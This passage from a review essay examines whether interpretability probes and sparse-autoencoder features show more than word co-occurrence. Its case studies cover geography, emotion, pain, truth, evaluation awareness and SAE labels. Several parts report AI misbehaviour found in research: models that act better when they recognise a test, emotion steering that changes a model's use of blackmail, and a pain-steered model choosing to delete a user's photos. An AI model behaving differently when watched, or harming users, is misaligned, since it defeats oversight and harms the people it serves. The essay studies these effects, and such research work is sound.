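Wikipedia2Vec receives the identity of each entity, whereas a language model has to infer it from the name. Barenholtz agrees that this makes the comparison unequal, but describes the entity vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once the right referent is known. This reply succeeds, because an existence proof requires only one example of a high score without any processing of context. However, it covers only scores up to about 0.8, and none of the static vectors reproduces Llama-2's 0.89 on coordinates or its median error of 758 kilometres.

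The entity vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place list. An article about a town usually names its country and region, so the vectors are learned from descriptions of the items being tested. Barenholtz lists this as a limitation, and addressing it would require retraining the entity vectors on other text. It matters less for the averaged word vectors, since the Word2Vec set was trained on Google News and still reaches 0.56 on coordinates. Items with an entity vector are also easier for the language models. Llama-2's R² is about 0.9 on places that have one and 0.7 on places that don't.

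The largest model in the comparison, Llama-2-7B, was released in 2023 and is tiny by 2026 standards. Barenholtz concedes that larger models may do more than coarse sorting and that the baseline should be compared with them. Gurnee and Tegmark's results support making that comparison, because going from 7 to 70 billion weights raised R² by 0.14 within New York City, though by only 0.03 on world places, where there was little room for improvement.

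Newer studies haven't settled the point. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tested commercial models that turn whole texts into vectors. They subtracted the vectors of late texts from those of early ones to get a time direction, then ranked other texts along it. They take the resulting order as further evidence of representations grounded in the real world. But their control picks the early and late texts at random, which tests only whether the order is better than chance. The vocabulary of presidential speeches, one of their datasets, changes with current events, so averaged word vectors might also put the speeches in order.

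*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studies much finer geography, within cities such as Los Angeles, using GPT, Qwen and Gemma models. Without special training, the models' activations for descriptions of locations fell into clusters that were scattered almost randomly across the city. Clusters show only the most prominent differences between activations, so a probe might still find coordinates in the activations. The result is still a reason not to assume that a newer model will have a detailed street map.

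### Whether a map learned from co-occurrence is still a map

Even if word associations explained everything a model represents about geography, the model would still have learned something about where places are. Karkada and colleagues therefore describe language models as developing "a form of perceptual grounding". Barenholtz also stresses how much of the world's structure simple word vectors capture.

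Psychologists have made a similar point about people. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) concludes that human mental maps can come from patterns in language, perception or both. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, argue that forming a geographical map doesn't strictly require spatial computation or a dedicated spatial memory. If a person can acquire a map partly by reading, a model's map can't be disqualified just because it came from text.

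The objection therefore stands, because explaining a map by co-occurrence accounts for its origin without showing that the map is absent. But the baseline does undermine Gurnee and Tegmark's inference that accurate probes are evidence of something beyond statistics.

A model can sort places into groups and also have a map. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that models locate places through nested regions, from large to small. A system that put every town in the right district and captured how the districts lie relative to each other would have a map at the resolution of districts. Country labels alone wouldn't be enough, because they don't show that Portugal borders Spain.

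The philosophy paper *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match between a model's internal states and the world is insufficient for the states to represent it, but that a match which plays an appropriate role could be enough. Marcus quotes the computer scientist Ernie Davis, who suggests a way to test whether a model uses such a match. Gurnee and Tegmark's plot puts a number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Davis reasons that if the model relied on that map, it should give correspondingly wrong distances to those cities, and bets that it doesn't.

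The probe, rather than the model, may have misplaced the cities. Changing the model's activations avoids this problem. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the value of one neuron in Llama-2-7B that tracked release dates, which changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Setting one location-sensitive neuron to zero hurt predictions most where the next word was often "Europe". The model evidently uses some of this information, but word associations can also supply labels as coarse as decades and continents. A stronger test would be to shift a town's activation along the probe's directions and check whether the model's answers about distances and bearings shift to match, especially for pairs of towns that texts rarely mention together.

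Barenholtz recommends another kind of test, on items whose location conflicts with the words around them. Cayenne, for example, is in South America but belongs to France, so texts about it share much of their vocabulary with texts about French towns. A probe on word vectors should therefore tend to place it too close to Europe. If a probe on a language model's activations placed many such towns correctly, and probes on word vectors, including entity vectors, did not, word associations would no longer adequately explain the model's results.

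## Emotion, pain, truth and awareness of being tested

Gurnee and Tegmark took their place names from a database, and nobody wrote the texts about places such as Lyon for use with a probe. Studies of emotion, pain, truth and awareness of being tested need some texts that have the property and some that lack it, and researchers usually write both sets themselves or have a language model write them. A probe can then use anything that differs between the sets. A story about grief that never contains the word *grief* can still mention a funeral or an empty chair, which a probe could detect instead of the emotion. If every test in a dataset is a multiple-choice question and no ordinary request is, a probe for "this is a test" can succeed by detecting the answer options.

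Most of these studies use a difference-in-means direction as their probe. The researcher averages the activations for texts with the property, subtracts the average for texts without it, and scores a new text by the dot product of its activation with the resulting vector. If the two sets of texts also differ consistently enough in topic or layout, the vector will include those differences too.

### Emotions in stories that never name them

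Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms. They then averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the overall average, and removed the directions that explain half the variance in its activations on emotionally neutral dialogues.

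The resulting 171 vectors resemble a standard scheme from psychology. Their largest component correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (valence), and the next largest correlates at 0.66 with ratings of how agitated it is (arousal). Adding the vectors to the model's activations changed its behaviour, including how often it used blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions", without implying that the model feels anything.

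The original stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote from the same prompt. Using averaged word vectors instead of activations gave a mean AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 for telling one emotion from the other eleven on new topics. Classifying the stories with these vectors gave the right emotion for 41 to 51 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for always choosing the most common emotion. Directions built only from the vectors for the twelve emotion words were right for 28 to 33 percent. Sofroniew and colleagues' own example for *desperate* describes a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife. It avoids that word but uses much of the vocabulary found near it in ordinary text.

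The ban therefore doesn't rule out word association. The rerun leaves open how much a language model adds, because it gives no language-model score on the same stories. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, provides a comparison of that kind. Hollowell generated a new set of 205,200 stories with Claude and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, in the version that Google had not yet trained as an assistant. The same analysis on Gemma's input embeddings, averaged over each story, shows what is present before any layer has processed the text:

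| Measure | Input embeddings | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the largest component with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of the second component with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine between *afraid* and *scared* | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Hollowell concludes that the network has to build its own representation of arousal. The table supports a narrower claim, because it covers only the second-largest component, and the embeddings may hold arousal in weaker directions. Earlier studies that Hollowell cites recovered human emotion ratings from static word vectors, even though only valence appeared among the leading components. Gemma's layers make arousal more prominent, but this result depends on the analysis. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation falls to 0.43, and Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated.

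Gemma's emotion vectors respond to more than the emotion's name. Across the vectors, 148 of the documents that ranked in a vector's top 20 from a large collection of ordinary text contained the emotion's own word, and that word was the highest-scoring token in only 9 of them. However, sixteen vectors for varieties of fear shared most of their top passages, and Hollowell compares them to "a single racing-heart detector". Vectors that followed the vocabulary around fear would be expected to overlap in this way.

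### Pain, and whose pain it is

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction specific to pain in 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Half of their 200 main texts describe pain, which for them includes grief, humiliation and repeated failure. The other half describe related things such as fear, anger or sunlight on the skin. A typical pain text is "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", and a fear text is "The footsteps behind me get closer. I feel:". On held-out texts, the models' pain directions had an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00.

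In Barenholtz's rerun, word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88 on the same texts. The sentences in a second set follow a rigid template and differ in only a word or two. On that set, word vectors scored 0.77 to 0.80 and the language models scored 0.85 to 0.94. An independent review had concluded that the separation was not lexical, because keyword counts scored only 0.73 and 0.67. Word vectors scored about halfway between keyword counts and the models.

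Word vectors also pass some of the study's finer checks. Descriptions of injuries that cause no pain score far below descriptions of pain in both the language models and the word vectors. Averaged vectors can't capture what a *no* applies to, so the difference must come from other words in the descriptions.

As another check, Tagliabue and colleagues compared the pain direction with a direction for fear and found a cosine of only 0.12. They point out that this is partly because the average they subtract to get the pain direction includes the fear sentences. When they subtract neutral sentences from both, the cosine rises to 0.58, and the cosine with negative emotion rises from 0.21 to 0.77. Barenholtz finds the same pattern in word vectors. The models are clearly better than word vectors at telling pain from intense pleasure and excitement. All 25 models separate the two, while word vectors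 reach an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71, which suggests that the word vectors' "pain" direction is partly a direction for intensity.

In the latest version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues ran a word-vector baseline themselves to test whether pain is the model's or the user's, a distinction that is hard to make from averaged word vectors. They scored 420 short conversations. In some, the user insults, rejects or gaslights the model; in others, the user describes their own suffering; the rest are neutral. The language models averaged 0.43 standard deviations for harm to the model and −0.60 for the user's suffering, a gap of 1.03. For four sets of word vectors, the gap was between −0.44 and 0.30.

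The form of the messages still explains some of this. The hostile conversations address the model as "you", so Tagliabue and colleagues also scored 60 kind messages that do the same. The kind messages averaged −0.03, which is 0.32 above the neutral conversations' average of −0.35. The hostile conversations averaged 0.78 above neutral, so about two fifths of the effect may come from addressing the model personally rather than from harm.

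In another control, the user aimed the same insults at themselves, so "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". This removed about half of the rise. The wording is almost the same, so vocabulary can't explain the half that disappeared. But Tagliabue and colleagues read the activation just before the model replies, and they acknowledge that the direction may track the pain of whoever is speaking rather than the model's own.

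Oddly, users who reported a migraine or a broken arm scored lowest on the pain direction of all 21 kinds of conversation, below casual chat. Three of the four sets of word vectors also ranked these conversations last or second to last, so vocabulary may explain part of the result. It doesn't explain all of it, because changing "I" to "he" or "she" in the original pain sentences lowered their average score from 0.84 to −0.07 in the language models but left it high in most of the word vectors.

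### What averaged words cannot test

Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly constant. For example, a message might say that someone has just taken a painkiller, with the dose ranging from ordinary to deadly across versions. The average word vector barely changes, and the vector for a number contains nothing about the drug. If the fear score rises steadily with the dose, the model must have combined the number with the drug. That would refute a co-occurrence null limited to fixed word associations, even if the model learned the combination from texts about overdoses.

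The baseline also cannot reproduce steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction, prompts about filling in forms or putting receipts in a drawer led to statements of worthlessness and failure. This is weak evidence by itself, since a direction tied to the vocabulary of pain should make such vocabulary more likely. The direction built on the templated sentences gave a more informative result. The words it directly promotes are physical, such as *burning* and *excruciating*, but steering with it mostly produced talk of being unworthy or lost. The later layers evidently did more than raise the probability of the words associated with the direction.

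Steering with the pain direction also changed choices. A fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion weights had to press one of two buttons. One would delete the photos of the user's children, and the other would flip a switch connected to nothing. The model chose to delete the photos in 75 percent of trials when steered with the pain direction, 59 percent with a sadness direction, 13 percent with random directions of the same length, and zero without steering.

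But the steered model chose a harmless button labelled as relieving its pain in only 56 percent of trials, compared with 86 percent when unsteered. On about half of the prompts that asked which button was "better" or "worse" to press, it named the harmful button as both. The steering seems to disrupt the model's avoidance of harm more than it produces behaviour like that of an animal in pain. When Tagliabue and colleagues removed the direction, 24 of the 25 models responded to hostile users essentially as before, although these models had shown little distress to begin with.

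### True or merely likely

The main rival explanation for a probe that seems to detect truth is that it detects only how probable the text is. "Lyon is in France" is both true and unsurprising. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, controlled for this with texts that state no facts but end in a likely or an unlikely word. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely endings were poor at distinguishing true from false statements. Negation also separates truth from probability well. "Lyon is not in France" is false, but *France* is a far more likely word than *Peru* after a mention of Lyon.

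Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that truth probes trained on ordinary statements failed to generalise to negated ones. A probe that had learned only that *Lyon* and *France* go together would fail in the same way, because that association indicates truth in an ordinary statement and falsehood in a negated one. Marks and Tegmark got better generalisation by training on statements together with their opposites, which makes the association useless to the probe.

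A truth direction might still arise from a kind of co-occurrence. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later in training, it developed a direction that separates true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next.

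Tracking whether a text's earlier statements are true helps a model predict later ones. Suppose half of all texts are reliable, the other half name one of 100 countries at random in every statement, and the model has memorised the right answers. If a text's first statement is true, the text is reliable with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.005), or 99 percent, and the model should give the right country a probability of about 99 percent in the next statement. If the first statement is false, every country is equally likely. A model that ignores whether the first statement is true must always give the right country a probability of about 50 percent. Using that information reduces the average loss on the second country from about 4.3 bits to 3.4.

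The direction still seems to be about truth despite this origin. True statements, rather than particular words, occur together here, and the network can benefit from this pattern only by comparing each statement with what it has memorised. A table of which words go together can't do that for whole statements, especially negated ones. But the network has memorised what its training texts assert, so where reliable-looking texts repeat a misconception, the direction should classify the misconception as true. Common misconceptions would therefore be a better test of such a direction than the locations of cities.

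### Tests that look like tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so researchers have tried to read this recognition from activations. The usual probe learns to tell benchmark questions from real users' requests. Benchmarks have a recognisable layout, so Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the purpose of a prompt and its format separately. Real requests became benchmark-style questions with the help of a language model, and the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark served as tests in casual form. The table gives the percentage of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as tests:

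| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test, casual format | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary use, casual format | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe's classifications track the prompt's format almost perfectly. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and casual requests in the probe's training data. Formal tone doesn't explain it either, because the probe almost never classified real requests rewritten in academic prose as tests.

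Devbunova takes the last column as a sign that a probe can learn the real distinction once format no longer reveals it. That conclusion is less secure, because each of the four kinds of prompt has its own origin and the second probe saw examples of all four in training, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. The casual tests are a particular problem. The first line of a dialogue contains little to indicate a test, so a perfect score on them may be better evidence that the probe recognises the dataset than that it recognises a test.

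Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied another choice, the wording of the prompts used to build the direction. Many researchers build it from prompts that announce a test and prompts that announce ordinary use, then score it on other texts. Two groups had compared such scores across models of different sizes and reported opposite trends. Noël wrote six announcements of each type, placed identical tasks inside them, and built a direction from each of the 36 pairs. A model's score was the largest |AUC − 0.5| at any layer, on 400 texts labelled as testing or ordinary use.

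For four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on which test announcement was paired with which announcement of ordinary use. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Changing only the announcement of ordinary use could move it from +0.94 to −0.82.

Correlations over four models are erratic, and pure noise would often give both signs too. But Noël found that each pair's trend was largely the same on separate halves of the 400 texts, so the choice of prompt does determine it. Both signs also appeared in two other model families. Noël measures how reliably a design ranks models with the ratio

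reliability = M / (M + P/k + I/n + R/(kn))

where M is the variance between models, P is the variance due to models responding differently to different prompts, I is the same for the texts, and R is the remainder. The design averages over k prompt pairs and n samples of texts. With one of each, as in current practice, reliability is 0.018. Unlimited texts would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. Even that is below the conventional target of 0.80, which about nine prompts would reach if the models really differed as much as published scores imply.

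The 400 texts have the same flaw as Devbunova's usual training data. A classifier that knows only which words each text contains separates the two labels with an AUC of 0.993. To see what a meaningless direction scores, Noël took the published pairs of activations aᵢ and bᵢ and gave each difference a random sign sᵢ:

d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

These directions reached 70 to 116 percent of the scores that one of the two groups had published for its Qwen models. A meaningless direction can do well on this test because the texts are so easy to separate, and because the score comes from the best layer and counts either sign of the direction as success.

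The trend reported by Chaudhary and colleagues held up better. Their correlation of 0.60 between score and model size across 15 models fell only to 0.56 after a correction for choosing the best layer. Noël could not run the harder test, the random-sign control, on those models.

Matched prompts can help with half of this problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their directions from 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, so benchmark layout can't affect the direction. In all six models they tried, the direction separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, which a random direction did not match. However, the scored texts still come from two different sources, and all 16 pairs come from one published set, so another set might give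 a different result.

Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the score predicts when a model mentions being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. However, at least 93.9 percent of responses contained no such mention, so there was little to predict. Steering in the test direction did make the models mention tests more often. To show that the score reflects recognition of a test, researchers would need matched texts for scoring too, with the same question in both settings and wordings that were not used to build the direction.

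### Wording that points to the wrong answer

A stricter approach is to write texts whose wording suggests the wrong label. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for a less contentious property, what a request requires from an AI system with access to tools. They labelled requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need further processing such as arithmetic, and whether they change something in the world, such as by making a booking. On 920 ordinary requests, probes reading Llama 3.1 8B's activation at the end of the prompt got all three labels right 94 percent of the time, compared with 83 to 86 percent for classifiers given only the text.

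They then tested the same probes on 220 misleading requests. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests looking up a live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. On these requests, the probes got all three labels right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 to 38.6 percent for the text-only classifiers. Three other models gave similar results.

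On the requests designed to mislead about further processing, a classifier based on word counts was right 44 percent of the time, worse than a coin flip, while the probe was right 67 percent of the time. The probes also beat a text-only classifier that used E5, a neural network that turns whole sentences into vectors. But the probes' own drop from 94 to 60 percent shows that they rely partly on the same cues as the text-only classifiers.

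The way the requests were selected may have helped the probes somewhat. GPT-5 wrote the requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 independently predicted their labels before screening them. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it may also favour requests that language models interpret correctly.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage for steps in mathematical reasoning, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. In Qwen3-8B, the probes had an average AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the best text-only classifier. On passages containing vocabulary typical of a different step, the probes still reached 0.919. Part of the probes' advantage may come from the text before each passage, which affects the activations but not the passage's own word counts. Blocking the model's attention to the earlier reasoning changed the representation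 at the start of a step.

The same design would work for emotion and pain. In a story about a widow who feels only relief at her husband's funeral, most of the words would wrongly suggest grief, so the story would test a grief probe the way Cayenne would test a location probe.

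## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a model's activations into thousands of features without using labels, and another language model then describes what each feature responds to. Unlike a probe, an SAE does not require researchers to choose a property in advance or write matched texts. The descriptions still need their own null baseline, because one can be convincing even if the feature reflects nothing the model learned.

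### From activations to labels

SAEs rest on an idea called superposition. A network may need to track far more features than an activation has numbers, but any one passage involves only a few of them. The network can therefore give each feature its own direction and add up the directions of the few that apply. An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the activation h into a list z of feature strengths, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths, which gives a reconstruction ĥ:

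z = f(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

The function f sets most of the strengths to zero, and the directions d₁ to dₘ are called the dictionary. Training adjusts W, b, c and the dictionary to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the SAE for using many features at once. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Each activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers. An SAE with 32 times as many features has 73,728 and might use 160 of them for each token.

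Labelling so many features by hand is impractical, so researchers automate it:

1. Collect the passages in which a feature is strongest.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a language model along with fresh passages, and ask it which of them activate the feature.
4. Score its answers, as an accuracy or an AUC.

In a variant called fuzzing, the scorer sees particular tokens highlighted and judges from the label whether the feature fires on them. In either form, the automatic interpretability score measures how well a label predicts when the feature fires, not whether the model learned the feature or uses it.

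### Labels on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
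| Randomised, embeddings included | Random | Random |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

In the two randomised versions, the random numbers had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. For every SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features and tested the labels.

In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained model and the three random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality was also similar. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found different scores for a trained one-layer transformer and a random one.

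The noise control has all its trained weights and still scores poorly, so trained weights aren't enough for a good score. The random versions score well without trained weights because each token always enters the network as the same vector, and random layers preserve word identity. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one feature fires on *trainers* and another on *papers*, and both are easy to label. Some labels sound more abstract than the features they describe. In a randomised model, the strongest examples for one feature contained the token *Stark*, as in "Starkville" and "Stark Raving Solutions", but its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

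Sparse structure in the text explains how an SAE can find such features. Any passage contains only a tiny part of the vocabulary, so we can think of the network's input as x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix M gives

Mx = (MD)z

The directions are new, but the list z is the same and just as sparse, so an SAE may still recover it. Real layers are nonlinear. To test the effect of such layers, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and GloVe word vectors through a small random network. SAEs could then reconstruct the outputs with fewer active features than they needed for the inputs. The same happened when the inputs were random noise, so random networks may create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

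### How abstract a feature is

Heap and colleagues did expect trained models to have more abstract features, and they propose measuring this by the spread of tokens on which a feature fires:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is token v's share of the feature's total activation in the passages where it activates most strongly. H, the entropy of that distribution, is 0 bits for a feature that fires only on *papers* and 2 bits for one that fires equally on four tokens.

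In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random ones it was generally lower and did not rise. Entropy alone isn't enough to tell whether a model is trained, because it was highest in the noise control, where features fire on unrelated tokens. The clearest difference appeared in a plot of entropy against interpretability score for each feature in Pythia-6.9B. In the random versions, features that fired on many tokens tended to have poor labels, while the trained model also had some with accurate labels.

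These features can't be detectors of one word, but they could still reflect word associations. A feature that fires on *development*, *growth* and *investment* would have high entropy and be easy to label, yet co-occurrence alone groups such words into topics, as it does in Karkada and colleagues' Wikipedia counts. To test this explanation, one could train an SAE on static word vectors, label its features, and compare their entropy and scores with those of features from a language model. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on GloVe vectors, but they measured only how sparsely the SAEs could reconstruct the vectors.

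### Random dictionaries on a trained model

A random transformer tests whether good scores require a trained model. Keeping the trained model and randomising part of the SAE tests whether they require a learned dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in three ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They froze the decoder's directions at random values, froze the encoder's directions at random values, or constrained each decoder direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The rest of the SAE trained normally.

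They compared these with fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as a profession, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Causal editing copies feature strengths from, say, "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK:

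| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The nearly frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability and the fully trained one scored 0.90, where guessing scores 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs.

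The match overstates how close any single baseline comes to the fully trained SAE, because it uses whichever baseline does best on each measure. The frozen decoder comes close on sparse probing but falls far behind on causal editing, and the nearly frozen decoder does the reverse. Across two models, three layers and two kinds of SAE, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

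The nearly frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. Let u be a feature's random starting direction and t a direction worth learning. In 2,304 dimensions the two are almost certainly close to perpendicular, so the SAE can move to

d = 0.8u + 0.6t

This stays within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with t, far more than chance. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting point almost never lies within 0.8 of a given meaningful direction, but a feature with a cosine of 0.6 has still learned a lot. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowered the causal editing score only to 0.681, but even that limit allows a cosine of about 0.31.

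The frozen-encoder baseline is more relevant for testing labels. A label describes only when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and both decoder baselines still train the encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. Even these features are computed from the activations of a trained model, so a random direction may pick up something the model learned.

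The scores are probably this close partly because the metrics are imprecise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the same tests repeatedly on one SAE for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the test's random seed. Two sparse-probing scores from single runs need to differ by at least 0.035 to be distinguished from this random variation, and 0.721 and 0.692 are closer than that. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, can detect differences of 0.004. Two other common metrics, which measure how well deleting features removes a chosen concept, fell during training at some settings, as if training made the SAE worse.

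Such metrics are unnecessary with artificial data, where the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. TopK found 99.9 percent of the directions in the same test. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, TopK found 43 percent and the other three designs found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

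A learned dictionary can still be much better than a random one. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used trained SAE dictionaries to initialize a different algorithm, again on artificial data. Agreement with the true features, where 1 is perfect, started at 0.87 with a TopK dictionary and 0.30 with a random one. The algorithm needed about 50 rounds of learning to catch up from the random start. The advantage was smaller for two other SAE designs.

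### Stability across seeds

If an SAE finds features that the model really has, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, only 30 percent were shared. In Pythia-160M, with 33,000 features per SAE, 42 percent were shared, and even with nine SAEs, about 35 percent of features appeared in just one.

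Unshared features had lower interpretability scores on average, but many had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others, comparing only decoder directions. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent in at most 5 percent. Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments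 of words, punctuation and other surface details.

The unstable features were not arbitrary either, since those from one SAE spanned nearly the same region of activation space as those from another. Two people can describe the same sheet of paper with different pairs of perpendicular arrows, and SAEs seem to be able to describe the same region with different features in a similar way. In an artificial test, features that shared a two-dimensional plane reappeared only about 25 percent of the time, while features with their own directions almost always reappeared. A feature that fails to reappear may therefore be one of several valid descriptions of something real, but its individual label then deserves little weight.

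### Measures that separate trained models from random ones

Stability also distinguishes GPT-2 from a random copy of itself. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a much smaller share of features was stable on the random copy, even though its features could still get high interpretability scores. This is a little surprising if SAEs on random models mostly detect single tokens, because the tokens are the same in every run. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 features, so each run may have covered a different set of tokens. If so, a larger dictionary might make the random model look more stable.

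Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at computation instead. They trained one SAE on the input of a layer's feed-forward network and another on its output, then measured how much each output feature changes when an input feature changes slightly:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂(output feature i) / ∂(input feature j)

If most of these values are near zero, each output feature depends on only a few input features. This sparsity was more common in trained Pythia models than in randomised ones. The difference was modest with ordinary SAEs but grew considerably when training also penalised large values of J. The interpretability scores hardly changed, so the penalty exposed a difference that does not show up in the labels. J describes what a layer does to its input, so this result is evidence about computation.

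A third measure needs only the dictionary. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give each of F features in d dimensions a leverage ℓᵢ, which is high if few other features point in similar directions, and compute

R = d / (F(F − d)) × (Σᵢ 1/ℓᵢ − F)

R is 1 when every feature has the same leverage, and random dictionaries score within 0.0005 of 1. SAEs trained on a random copy of a model scored 1.004 to 1.007, lower than SAEs trained on the real model in all ten layers compared. Training a language model evidently makes the features' directions less evenly spread. But this comparison covers only one pair of models. No fixed cut-off would identify a trained model, because one of the published matrices that Borobia and colleagues measured scored only 1.0055, which is within the random copy's range.

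### Reasoning features and inserted words

All these nulls leave the labels of a trained model's features largely untested. Several research groups have reported SAE features for reasoning, which they found by comparing text in which a model works through a problem with ordinary text. The two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, since worked solutions are full of words like *wait* and *let*. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such words are enough to activate the features:

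1. Record each feature's highest strength in short passages of reasoning and of ordinary text.
2. Rank the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread, and keep the top 100.
3. For each of these, find the tokens and short phrases on which it fires most strongly in the reasoning text.
4. Insert a few of them into ordinary passages and measure, again with Cohen's d, how much the feature's strength rises.

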